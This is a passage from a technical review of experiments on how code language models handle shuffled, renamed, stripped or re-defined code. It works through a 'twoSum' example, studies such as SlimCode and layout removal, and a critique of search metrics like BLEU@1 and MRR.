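Their `twoSum` example shows the size of the difference. The version that tries every pair of numbers with two nested loops shares 67 of the 103 tokens in the table-based version, counting repeats, even though both use the names `twoSum`, `nums` and `target`. A line-shuffled copy of the table-based version shares all 103. It would also score higher on a measure that accounts for order, such as the number of matching pairs of neighbouring tokens. Any sensitivity to surface text, whether or not it depends on order, would therefore lead a model to prefer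 the shuffled copy.

The scores even count against the strict version of the claim. If an embedding depended only on which tokens occur, a shuffled copy would have exactly the same embedding as the original, with a similarity of 1. No other program could be closer, and every model would score 0 in the last column. Before continued training, the models scored between 26% and 45%. Changing the order of a few lines therefore did move the embeddings, and in many cases it moved them further than switching to a different author's program did. (How far averaged embeddings register order varies with the model and the way of averaging, as *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) found for English text.)

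A fairer test would give the model two shuffled copies of the original, one with a harmless swap and one with a harmful swap. Both would contain all the original tokens, so a model that ignored order could only guess. The test could also remove the near copy and score the model on finding other people's solutions, as the 2023 search experiment with `twoSum` did for its shuffled condition.

### What continued training changed

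Huang and colleagues then tried to correct the models with a method they call Next Token Prediction+. It continues a model's training on three versions of each function at once and adds up the three losses:

- On the original code, the model predicts the next token as usual.
- On renamed code, it has to predict the tokens of the original, including the original names.
- On line-shuffled code, it predicts the next token in the undamaged part, but has to output a special "void" token throughout the shuffled part.

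All three models improved on every comparison, as the table above shows. To find out where the gains came from, Huang and colleagues also trained Code Llama 7B on each part separately.

| Added training | Other solution against unrelated program | Renamed copy against unrelated program | Other solution against line-shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.91 | 1.54 | 36.82 |
| Original code | 75.80 | 3.66 | 47.15 |
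| Renamed code | 68.66 | 42.20 | 32.13 |
| Line-shuffled code | 68.32 | 1.83 | 72.27 |

Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other, though it should have if it had taught the model what programs compute. Training on shuffled code barely changed the renaming score, and training on renamed code made the shuffling score slightly worse. Ordinary training on more Java and Python accounted for a ten-point rise in the last column, although Huang and colleagues describe the change there as insignificant.

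The void token suggests a simpler explanation for the 72.27%. A model predicts each next token from the final vector at the current position. If it must predict the void token throughout a shuffled passage, the vectors there will probably become similar to one another and unlike those of normal code, and averaging them will move the whole program's embedding away from the original. This only requires the model to detect that some lines are out of place, not to work out what the program does.

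The models also became slightly better at completing code. Code Llama 7B, for instance, predicted 86.69% of tokens correctly in a Java test, up from 83.11%. The separate training runs cover only the selection test, so extra training on ordinary code might explain this gain too.

### Summaries of shuffled code

Shen and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5-turbo write a one-sentence summary of each program and used ROUGE-L to measure its overlap with a human description. They shuffled a quarter, half or all of the tokens, then did the same with only the identifiers. They also tried permuting the names consistently.

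| Shuffle | None | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 18.75 | 17.97 | 17.80 | 15.04 |
| Identifier occurrences | 18.75 | 18.20 | 17.76 | 14.87 |
| Names, consistently | 18.75 | – | – | 16.88 |

When every token was out of place but the meaningful names remained, the model still scored 15.04 on this task, about the same as the 14.97 it scored on intact programs with neutral names.

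Full shuffling lowered the score from 18.75 to 15.04. Intact programs with misleading names scored 12.76, so a summary of roughly the wrong thing still gets two thirds of the original score. That leaves a usable range of about six points, and the drop from full shuffling covers more than half of it.

Shen and colleagues caution that a summary can score well by getting the topic right without describing the function accurately, and that asking for a single sentence may make this easier. They didn't see a comparable pattern in the other tasks they tried. They consider the scores compatible with a model that uses word statistics for rough summaries, but not evidence that the model works internally as a bag of words.

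A model could in principle summarise shuffled code by first working out the original order. This is often possible in English. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, found that the words of a sentence can rarely be rearranged to say something substantially different. The original order is harder to recover in code, since `target - nums[i]` and `nums[i] - target` contain the same tokens but give different results.

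Some evidence also suggests that models can identify the meaning of scrambled text without recovering its order. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, scrambled fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Models often explained an expression correctly but failed to restore it. GPT-4o restored 23% of the expressions when it answered directly and 38% when it reasoned first, while DeepSeek-V3.2 restored 20% and 62%. These expressions are only loosely comparable to unfamiliar code because models may have memorized them.

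The consistent permutation lowered performance by less than two points, but it can matter a great deal for a single program. In a code completion example, Shen and colleagues took a function named `mean_absolute_deviation` and swapped its name with that of its variable `mean`. GPT-3.5-turbo then returned the variable now called `mean_absolute_deviation`, which actually held the mean. They suggest that the model relied on the variable's new name to determine what it held. It may equally have followed the function's new name, `mean`, and returned the mean. In both readings, the model used names according to their position, which a bag-of-words model couldn't do.

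### Reordering the definitions in a repository

Shuffling code doesn't have to break it if the units are large enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reordered whole functions, classes and methods within Python files. Most of these can go anywhere, because a function can call another that appears further down the file. But a class must come after the class it extends, and a default argument must come after the name it uses. Chen and colleagues recorded these constraints in a graph and picked a random order that satisfied them all. They kept the result only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the bug the model had to fix was still there.

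The models worked as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public projects. The figures are percentages of issues solved, averaged over three random versions of each repository. "All changes" adds a reworded problem statement and rewritten code near the bug.

| Model | Unchanged | Definitions reordered | Names replaced | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
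| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 43.0 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 43.4 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 72.0 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

Reordering lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and only the drop for GPT-5.4-mini was statistically significant. That model also took 18% more actions and read 62% more input. Replacing names lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, but it also changed more of the code. To save computation, Chen and colleagues reordered only the files involved in the known fix, while the new names applied to the whole repository. They also kept the order of the code inside each function, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models use the sequence of statements.

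A function's position in the input can affect a model's accuracy even when the model has never seen the project. *Order Matters!* (2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model located faults more accurately when the faulty method came early in otherwise identical input.

Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in memorisation. Before the main experiment, they found signs that each model already knew something specific about more than 65% of the issues. They therefore repeated the full set of changes on 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, though it took 8% more actions on the altered code. This is consistent with the earlier losses coming from familiarity with the original projects. It isn't conclusive, because with so few solved issues, a loss in proportion to the earlier one would have been only four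 or five.

### Models trained on shuffled sentences

Researchers studying ordinary language have also shuffled the training data. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained the language model RoBERTa from scratch on English sentences in which no word kept its original position. They then fine-tuned it on normal text for various tasks. On average, it scored only 3.3 points below a model trained on normal sentences from the start. On PAWS, a paraphrase test designed to require word order, it scored 89.69%, while the normally trained model scored 94.49%.

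A version trained on normal text without any information about position scored just 57.22% on PAWS, which suggests that order still matters. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) partly explains how models trained on shuffled text could still learn about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words before the tokenizer split them, so the fragments of each word stayed together and the model could still learn which tokens were neighbours. Likewise, shuffling `twoSum` before tokenization keeps the pieces of `containsKey` together, while shuffling it afterwards scatters them.

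The results also depended on the choice of tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues measured an average gap of 8.1 points between the normal and the shuffled model on a group of harder tests, including some that require working out whom a pronoun refers to.

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree from the same shuffled model's vectors. The probe recovered at most 9.3% of the links between words, compared with 81.5% for BERT, a similar model trained on normal text. In their 2021 study, Sinha and colleagues had reported that shuffled models did well on some syntactic probes, occasionally almost matching the normal model. The difference in probes may explain the disagreement. Vigneaux and colleagues used a simple linear map, whereas Ravishankar and colleagues describe the 2021 study's method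 as acting "more like a parser", so it could have supplied some of the grammar itself.

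## Removing keywords, brackets and punctuation

Shuffling leaves every token somewhere in the program, whereas removal takes some of them away. This is `twoSum` without its thirteen keywords:

```text
[] twoSum([] nums, target) {
    Map<Integer, Integer> dic = HashMap<Integer, Integer>();
    (i = 0; i < nums.length; i++) {
        (dic.containsKey(target - nums[i]))
            [] {dic.get(target - nums[i]), i};
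            dic.put(nums[i], i);
    }
    null;
}
```

And this is `twoSum` without its 47 separators:

```text
public int twoSum int nums int target
    Map < Integer Integer > dic = new HashMap < Integer Integer >
    for int i = 0 i < nums length i ++
        if dic containsKey target - nums i
            return new int dic get target - nums i i
        else
            dic put nums i i
    return null
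```

Neither version compiles, though a programmer could probably work out what each was meant to do. A model's performance on them depends partly on how the experimenter removes the tokens.

### Four ways to remove a token

The line `dic.put(nums[i], i);` has twelve tokens, seven of them separators. An experimenter could remove the separators in any of these ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the characters | `dicputnumsi i` |
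| Leave a blank | `dic put nums i i` |
| Insert a MASK token | `dic MASK put MASK nums MASK i MASK MASK i MASK MASK` |
| Substitute a random separator | `dic , put ] nums ; i ( . i { )` |

Deleting the characters fuses neighbouring words, so it damages the identifiers too. It also shortens the sequence and moves later tokens to earlier positions. In the full function, `null` is token 101 of 103, but without the separators it would be token 56.

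Replacing each separator with a space keeps the words apart but may not preserve their positions in the token sequence. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, attaches a space to the word that follows it, as Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Coders Are Among Us*. The model then receives a sequence about as short as if the separators had been deleted without a replacement, and the two uses of `i`, one as an index and the other as a stored value, end up side by side.

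Replacing each missing subword with a MASK token, the marker for hidden tokens in masked language modelling, keeps the remaining tokens in place but also signals to the model that something is missing. CodeBERT was trained with this marker, but many models that only predict the next token have no equivalent. Even a model that has one may not have been trained with it on the task at hand. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the example of a model fine-tuned to classify single words as positive or negative. If MASK replaces the word, the model always gives the same answer, which depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights.

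Random substitution roughly preserves length, position and the usual amount of punctuation, but it adds false information. If `while` replaces `return` in the last statement, the input has a wrong keyword as well as a missing one. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) proposes a less disruptive version, which averages the model's predictions over many possible tokens and gives likelier tokens more weight. For a semicolon at the end of a Java line, nearly all the weight would probably fall on the semicolon itself, so this method would show almost no effect.

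Experimenters with access to a model's internals can also leave the text unchanged and set the attention to chosen tokens to zero. The model then can't use those tokens, but the others keep their positions. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over this method, deletion and MASK tokens, so that no single method determines the result. For code, reporting the methods separately would be more informative, because a large difference between deletion and masking would suggest that the shift in positions caused by deletion matters.

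### What the categories contain

Five of the thirteen keywords in `twoSum` are `int`, which is a type, so deleting Java's keywords removes some type information. The types `Integer` and `Map` remain because Java counts them as identifiers. Only `for`, `if`, `else` and the two uses of `return` direct the order of execution, so an experimenter studying control flow should delete only those five keywords.

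Punctuation marks also serve different purposes. All four full stops in `twoSum` connect an object to one of its methods or fields, and without its full stop, `dic.put` is no longer a method call. Square brackets mark `nums` as a list in the function's first line and select one of its elements in `nums[i]`. Deleting punctuation by simple text matching would also turn the number `2.0` into `20` and strip the punctuation from any message in quotation marks.

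The share of code removed also varies with the language and the tokenizer. Keywords, separators and operators make up 70 of the 103 tokens in `twoSum`, or 68%. *Token Sugar* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that such syntax made up 25.5% of the tokens in a large collection of Python code. That figure counts GPT-4's subwords, while the `twoSum` figure counts the compiler's tokens, so the two aren't directly comparable.

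### Symbols that a reader can restore

Removing a symbol takes no information away from a reader who can restore it from the grammar. For example, if the semicolon after `return null` is missing, anyone who knows Java can put it back, because the next token is a closing brace. In JavaScript, many semicolons are optional.

By contrast, removing brackets that set the order of operations can silently change the result. A version of `twoSum` that looks for three numbers might calculate `target - (nums[i] + nums[j])`. With a target of 12 and the numbers 2 and 7, the result is 3. Without the parentheses, it is 12 − 2 + 7, or 17. The expression is still valid Java, so nothing in it shows that the parentheses are missing.

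Sun, Du and colleagues designed SimPy, a compressed form of Python that leaves out unnecessary symbols but converts back to the same syntax tree. It omits the colon after an `if` condition, the parentheses around a function's parameters, and the word `import` in lines that begin with `from`. In each case, the neighbouring tokens still show where one part ends and the next begins. The commas in a list were harder to remove. Python joins adjacent strings, so `['1', '2']` without its comma becomes a list with the single item `'12'`. The designers had to introduce a new symbol for joining strings before they could replace these commas with spaces.

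A symbol that a parser can restore may still help a model trained on code that contains it. Sun, Du and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on ordinary Python, and it solved 10.00% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. After further training on a tenth of the same code in SimPy, it solved 2.07% working in SimPy. When the further training used all of the code, it solved 10.12%. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

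These figures don't isolate the effect of removing punctuation, because SimPy also replaces keywords and other symbols with 78 new tokens that the models had to learn. The models that recovered had also seen the training code twice, once in each form. But the results suggest that a model may need training on a new form of code before it can use it, even if the code still contains all the necessary information.

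### What search and summaries can do without

Researchers first looked for dispensable tokens because shorter inputs take less computation to process. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) used attention weights to choose which tokens to delete, and concluded that CodeBERT focuses on keywords, method signatures and return statements. In *Natural Is the Best* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues argued that attention varies too much between models to be a reliable guide. They deleted one category of tokens at a time from Java functions and measured how far the models' scores fell.

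They tested CodeBERT and CodeT5, another early code model, on search and summarization. They scored search by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right result comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. They scored summaries by BLEU-4, which counts the sequences of up to four words that a summary shares with a human description. The table gives each fall as a percentage of the original score.

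| Removed | Share of tokens (search / summaries) | CodeBERT, search | CodeT5, search | CodeBERT, summaries | CodeT5, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 51.4 / 52.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Identifiers | 15.5 / 15.7 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Control structures | 11.9 / 16.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Method calls | 37.5 / 35.5 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Method signature | 16.0 / 11.4 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 14.6 | 18.9 |
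| Random tokens | 50 / 50 | 17.8 | 14.4 | 19.0 | 15.5 |

The last row controls roughly for the amount of code deleted. Removing a random half of the tokens lowered CodeBERT's search performance about six times as much as removing the symbols, which make up about half of the tokens.

"Symbols" here includes operators. Removing symbols from `twoSum` would delete 57 tokens and turn `target - nums[i]` into `target nums i`. Losing the minus sign may not matter for search or a one-sentence summary, but a model would need it to predict the function's output.

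The label "Control structures" covers conditions as well as keywords, so removing them from `twoSum` would delete 30 tokens, only three of them keywords (`for`, `if` and one `int`). The small losses in that row therefore don't show how much the keywords contributed. "Identifiers" covers only names used as values in expressions. Removing these would delete 16 of the 31 identifier occurrences in `twoSum` and leave the function's name, its parameter list and every method name in place. The models probably depend on names more than that row suggests, and the heavy losses from removing the signature support this.

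Wang, Li and colleagues combined these results into SlimCode, a procedure that deletes the least important categories first. With half of the tokens deleted, CodeBERT's search score fell by only 2.0% and CodeT5's summary score by 1.3%. Scores rose slightly in a few other settings. The models cut off inputs beyond a certain length, so deleting brackets could make room for more informative words.

However, Wang, Li and colleagues deleted the tokens from the training data as well as the test data. Their scores therefore show that models can learn to do the tasks without punctuation, but not whether a model trained on normal code uses it. *LEANCODE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same first author, applied SlimCode only to the test data. With half of the tokens removed, CodeBERT's search score fell by 18.2% and CodeT5's summary score by 29.3%.

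The two experiments also had different limits on input length, but the lack of training on shortened code probably caused much of the gap. Even without that training, lighter deletion did little harm. CodeBERT's search score was unchanged when 20% of the tokens were removed and fell by 3.6% at 30%. At 40%, it fell by 12.9%, although SlimCode would still have been deleting mostly symbols and tokens outside the main categories.

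Without retraining, larger models' scores fell less. Wang, Ding and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether descriptions matched pieces of code, and its score fell from 0.82 to 0.763 when SlimCode removed half of the tokens. They told the model in the prompt that the code was incomplete, which may have helped. Its summary score hardly changed, but that score started low and changed little under any deletion method.

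In an earlier version of the matching test, Wang, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's score fell from 0.85 on the original code to 0.78 without symbols and 0.66 without identifiers. Guessing would score 0.50. The results were erratic, though, as GPT-4 scored 0.74 when SlimCode deleted 40% of the code but 0.87 when it deleted 50%, which was higher than on the original code. The test had only 400 examples, so small differences between categories are weak evidence.

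Wang, Li and colleagues described their ranking of categories as independent of both model and task. He, Wang and Chen (2025), in *CODEPROMPTZIP*, found that it does depend on the task. They ranked each type of token by how much deletion saved for each unit of harm:

priority = percentage of code removed / percentage fall in score

By this measure, the search figures for CodeBERT in the table give symbols a priority of about 18 and identifiers a priority of about 1.2. He and colleagues applied the measure to GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro without retraining them. Method calls were more dispensable than symbols when the models wrote checks for unit tests, but less dispensable when they suggested code from a description. The order within each task was the same for both models. The damaged code was only a worked example in the prompt, so the models didn't have to interpret or repair it to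 complete the task.

### Indentation, spaces and line breaks

Java, C++ and C# programs contain a lot of layout that the compiler ignores. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed this layout but kept all the keywords and punctuation, so the syntax tree stayed the same. This cut the number of input tokens by 24.5% on average. The reduction was 34.9% in Java, 31.1% in C++ and 25.3% in C#, but only 6.5% in Python, where indentation and line breaks are part of the grammar.

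Ten models then filled in the missing middle of a program, given a description of the problem. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed their tests, first with normal layout and then without it.

| Model | C++ | C# | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.1 → 76.8 | 87.7 → 86.8 | 70.7 → 71.3 | 81.8 → 85.2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 90.3 → 87.7 | 68.5 → 69.0 | 84.5 → 87.0 |
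| Gemini 1.5 | 68.5 → 67.2 | 77.4 → 76.4 | 67.9 → 67.9 | 71.2 → 71.8 |
| MagiCoder | 65.9 → 64.3 | 73.6 → 73.6 | 63.7 → 63.7 | 44.2 → 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7 → 61.8 | 76.7 → 77.7 | 63.1 → 65.6 | 66.4 → 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4 → 62.4 | 78.3 → 77.7 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 52.1 → 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 49.0 → 46.8 | 51.6 → 48.7 | 56.1 → 58.9 | 50.9 → 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.2 → 46.8 | 45.6 → 49.1 | 47.9 → 51.3 | 66.7 → 63.9 |
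| GPT-3.5-turbo | 31.5 → 38.2 | 47.8 → 50.6 | 36.9 → 43.4 | 73.6 → 70.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 16.9 → 12.7 | 15.4 → 15.7 | 15.8 → 17.7 | 20.9 → 20.3 |

The largest drop was 4.2 points, for Phi-3.5 in C++, and none of the drops was statistically significant. Four of the gains were significant, those for GPT-4o in Python, Qwen 2.5 in C++, and GPT-3.5-turbo in C++ and Java. No model's score dropped in Java. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen plenty of unformatted Java in training.

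Removing only one kind of layout sometimes lowered scores more than removing all of it. Gemini 1.5 passed 76.4% of the C# tests with all optional layout removed, but 71.1% with only the indentation removed. In Java, it scored 67.9% with everything removed and 62.8% with only the line breaks removed. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o showed no such effect. Pan and colleagues think that half-formatted code may be rarer in training data than code with no formatting. If so, the harm from a deletion depends partly on how rare the resulting code is in training data.

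Layout is dispensable in these languages because punctuation carries most of the same information. Layout can also partly replace punctuation, since a line break can mark where a missing semicolon belongs. Removing both at once would make each harder to restore, because each is a clue to the other.

Even Java and C# need some spaces. When Pan and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to leave out all formatting in its own code, it ran words together, as in `staticboolHasCloseElements`, and its C# score fell from 76.4% to 4.4%.

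### Keywords and operators with new meanings

Researchers can also test a model's use of keywords by changing what the keywords look like, or what the symbols around them mean, and telling the model the new rules. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small language similar to C. Each prompt contained the grammar, a program and a formal semantics, a list of rules that define exactly what each construct does. The model had to decide whether the program would run or stop with an error and, if it would stop, which rule the program broke.

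They started with 491 working programs and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, division by zero, taking a remainder after division by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. They then changed the language in two ways:

- KeywordSwap exchanges the meanings of familiar operators. The rules now define `+` as subtraction, `-` as addition and `<` as "greater than". Despite the name, keywords such as `if` and `while` keep their usual meanings.
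- KeywordObf replaces both operators and keywords with unfamiliar symbols, and the rules define each one.

If `twoSum` were written in such a language, KeywordSwap would require a model to read `target - nums[i]` as an addition. For a target of 9 and a first number of 2, the number to look for would be 11 instead of 7.

On short programs written by people, median accuracy fell by 19 percentage points under KeywordSwap and by 32 under KeywordObf. The strongest models didn't all follow this order. With one of the two sets of rules that Marinov and colleagues used, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 98% with the normal language, 71% with swapped operators and 88% with unfamiliar symbols. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, when asked to reason step by step, scored 97%, 78% and 68% in the same three conditions.

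*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study that introduced the two changes, found that swapping operators usually hurt performance much more than replacing them with unfamiliar symbols. The study asked models for the final value of every variable. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell from 95% to 3% with swapped operators, but only to 77% with unfamiliar symbols.

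The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the reversal. When the task is to predict a final value, a model that reads `+` in the usual way even once is likely to get it wrong. But only one of the five faults in the later study, division by zero, directly involves an operator whose meaning has changed. Two of the others depend on recognising `break`, `continue` and the loops around them, which KeywordObf disguises and KeywordSwap leaves unchanged. Marinov and colleagues found that the unfamiliar symbols reduced performance most on these two faults. The symbols also changed between the studies, from rare letters that tokenizers split into pieces to shapes that are each a single token.

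Neither study measures what happens when a keyword is missing. If a new symbol replaces `while` everywhere and the prompt explains the change, no information is lost, much as with consistent renaming. The model must find the right rule, apply it each time the symbol appears and, if operators are swapped, ignore a meaning it learned in training. A model could fail at this and still recognise a loop whose `while` had been deleted, by guessing the missing word from the surrounding code, while a model that follows rules well might struggle with a deletion that no rule explains.

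The normal version of the language doesn't test rule-following, because a model can rely on what it already knows about C. GPT-5-mini predicted the final values correctly for every short program without seeing any rules. The altered versions show how much such a score depends on familiar symbols, which for some models is very little. In the study by Thimmaiah and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% on short programs with the normal language, 98% with swapped operators and 100% with unfamiliar symbols. But on machine-generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, it scored 69%, 39% and 47% respectively.

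## Measuring the effect in embeddings and linear probes

Search scores and summaries show the effect of a perturbation only at the end of a whole task. Experimenters can also measure the effect in the embeddings, either by comparing the vectors of different programs or by training a simple classifier on them. Two experiments, from 2022 and 2023, compared names, keywords and punctuation this way. In one, names mattered far more than anything else, and in the other, punctuation usually mattered most. Both used models that are very small by present standards, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but the reasons they disagree apply to newer models too.

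### The search experiment with `twoSum`

Huang and colleagues used programs from CodeNet, a large collection of solutions to programming problems. They took the first 1,000 problems, because later ones tend to have fewer valid solutions, and sampled ten solutions to each. They discarded very short programs, which might be wrong answers, and removed all comments. This left 7,454 Java programs. They also prepared 4,508 C# programs, but their search results cover only Java.

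UniXcoder turned each program into one vector of 768 numbers, the average of the token vectors from the last of its twelve layers. The task was zero-shot code-to-code search, which Guo and colleagues devised when they introduced UniXcoder. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no training on the task. Each program serves in turn as the query, and the experimenter ranks the candidates by cosine similarity to it. A result is correct if it solves the same problem as the query.

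In each altered condition, Huang and colleagues left the queries unchanged and made one of four changes to all the candidates. They replaced the identifiers with DOBF's placeholders, shuffled the code, deleted the keywords, or replaced the structural symbols with blanks.

### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose that three other programs solve the same problem as the query, and that the model ranks them 2nd, 4th and 20th.

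| Measure | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| P@10 (precision at 10) | Share of the top ten results that are correct | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Average precision | Share of correct results down to each correct one, averaged | (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/20) / 3 = 0.38 |

Averaging reciprocal rank and average precision over all queries gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and the mean average precision (MAP). MAP is the better summary when a query has several correct results, because it takes all of them into account, while MRR depends only on the first.

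Huang and colleagues add BLEU@1, the BLEU score between the query and the top result. It measures shared wording, not correctness, so a program that solves a different problem in similar words can score well.

They describe P@10 differently from the table above, as the percentage of queries with a correct program among the top ten results, which *Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Code Search without Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls top-k accuracy. That description is inconsistent with their results on unaltered code, where P@10 was 23.81 and MRR was 36.03. If only 23.81% of queries had a correct program in the top ten, the reciprocal rank for each of the others would be at most 1/11, and MRR could not exceed 0.2381 + 0.7619/11, or about 31%. They probably calculated the usual precision, which is the percentage of the top ten results that are correct.

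### What happened to the rankings

The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the unaltered candidates.

| Candidates | MAP | P@10 | MRR | BLEU@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 28.78 | 23.81 | 36.03 | 53.49 |
| Shuffled | 26.88 (−6.6%) | 22.50 (−5.5%) | 41.97 (+16.5%) | 73.58 (+37.6%) |
| Keywords deleted | 29.49 (+2.5%) | 24.30 (+2.1%) | 40.21 (+11.6%) | 83.09 (+55.3%) |
| Symbols deleted | 26.38 (−8.3%) | 21.91 (−8.0%) | 40.38 (+12.1%) | 19.90 (−62.8%) |
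| Identifiers replaced | 9.62 (−66.6%) | 8.43 (−64.6%) | 18.23 (−49.4%) | 2.59 (−95.2%) |

The scores on unaltered code can't be compared directly with those from other collections. When Guo and colleagues ran the same Java task with 23,530 functions, UniXcoder's MAP was 16.12, probably in part because there were more wrong programs it could retrieve.

Huang and colleagues concluded that identifiers and structural symbols are core information, and that shuffling the code or deleting its keywords does not hurt the model's performance. The evidence for identifiers is strong, since replacing them had by far the largest effect on every measure and cut MAP by two thirds.

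Newer models have the same weakness. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for C and C++ code search, found that every model, including strong recent ones such as Voyage-code-3 and Nomic-emb-code, performed much worse when neutral or random names replaced the originals. The drop was largest for the most complex code. OASIS, whose developers trained it on data designed to make it more robust, lost the least among the models with public weights.

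The case for symbols is much weaker. Deleting them lowered MAP by 2.40 points, and shuffling lowered it by 1.90. Huang and colleagues give no margins of error, and a half-point difference is weak evidence that symbols are core information and order is dispensable. The gap in P@10 is similarly small. Only BLEU@1 clearly separates deletion from shuffling, and the reason has little to do with the model.

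### Why BLEU@1 collapses without punctuation

If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a candidate's sequences of one, two, three and four tokens that also occur in the query, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for candidates shorter than the query.

Suppose the query is `twoSum` and the model finds the best possible match, `twoSum` itself without its 47 separators. All 56 remaining tokens occur in the query, so p₁ is 1. But only 26 of the 55 neighbouring pairs do, because most tokens in the original have a bracket, comma, full stop or semicolon between them. For runs of three and four tokens, the counts are 13 of 54 and 6 of 53. The length penalty is e^(1 − 103/56), or 0.43. The BLEU score for this perfect retrieval is therefore about 15 out of 100.

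Repeating the calculation for the other changes allows a comparison. The second column compares `twoSum` with its altered copy, counting the compiler's tokens. The third gives the averages reported by Huang and colleagues.

| Change | `twoSum` and its own copy | Reported BLEU@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines shuffled | 89 | 73.58 |
| Keywords deleted | 73 | 83.09 |
| Symbols deleted | 15 | 19.90 |
| Identifiers replaced | 50 | 2.59 |

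BLEU@1 will therefore be low whenever the symbols are missing, whatever the model retrieves, so a low score isn't evidence that the model needs them.

Huang and colleagues illustrate both line shuffling and token shuffling without specifying which one produced the search results. The comparison indicates that they almost certainly shuffled lines. If all the tokens had been in random order, hardly any sequences of four would have survived, and the average could not have reached 73.58. Since line shuffling leaves most neighbouring tokens together, the small fall in MAP is weak evidence about how much the order of tokens within a line matters.

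### Scores that rose when the code got worse

Oddly, MRR rose under three of the four changes that damaged the candidates, and BLEU@1 rose under two. BLEU@1 most likely rose because the candidates included an altered copy of the query itself.

In the unaltered condition, Huang and colleagues must have excluded the query from its own results. Otherwise it would have ranked first every time, with a similarity of 1, and both MRR and BLEU@1 would have been 100. A filter that removes only exact matches would not remove an altered copy. Their definition of a correct result covers all solutions to the same problem and doesn't explicitly exclude the copy.

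This is an inference, but the keyword condition supports it. With intact candidates, the top result overlapped with the query by 53.49. Deleting keywords from the candidates raised the overlap to 83.09, although it should make another author's program less like the query. The increase is easy to explain if the top result was usually the query's own text without its keywords.

If copies counted as correct and came first for most queries, MRR would have risen to well above 50, but it rose only to 40.21. If the copies didn't count as correct, they would have pushed the real answers down the list and lowered MRR. No simple explanation fits every column, and the measures may come from different lists of candidates.

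The doubt matters most for the small effects. If each query's own copy counted as correct, it would have raised MAP, so the true losses from shuffling, deleting keywords and deleting symbols could be larger than they appear. It would also have raised the score for renamed candidates, so the large identifier effect is, if anything, an underestimate. Repeating the experiment without these copies would resolve the doubt with little effort.

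Deleting reserved keywords reduced MAP the least, but the intermediate language that Huang and colleagues then built still keeps them, along with names and data types.

### Altering one program or both

Renaming only the candidates tests whether the model matches names between programs. A query that contains `nums` and `target` may be close to another solution partly because both contain those names. The renaming removes them from every candidate, so a model that relied on the shared names would score lower, even if it also represented perfectly how each program works. The experiment shows that names helped UniXcoder connect one program to another, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model needs names to represent a single program.

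*Out of Order* (2020) tested models that decide whether two English questions mean the same thing, and put the words of the first question in random order. More than 83% of the originally correct predictions stayed the same. The shuffled question still shared the same words with the other one, so a model that compared only vocabulary would give the same answer.

Huang and colleagues also compared the similarity of solutions to the same problem with that of solutions to different problems, replacing names in neither program of a pair, in one, or in both. The more names they replaced, the more the two sets of similarities overlapped, and the closer all the similarities moved to 1. They took this as further evidence that the model needs names to tell programs apart.

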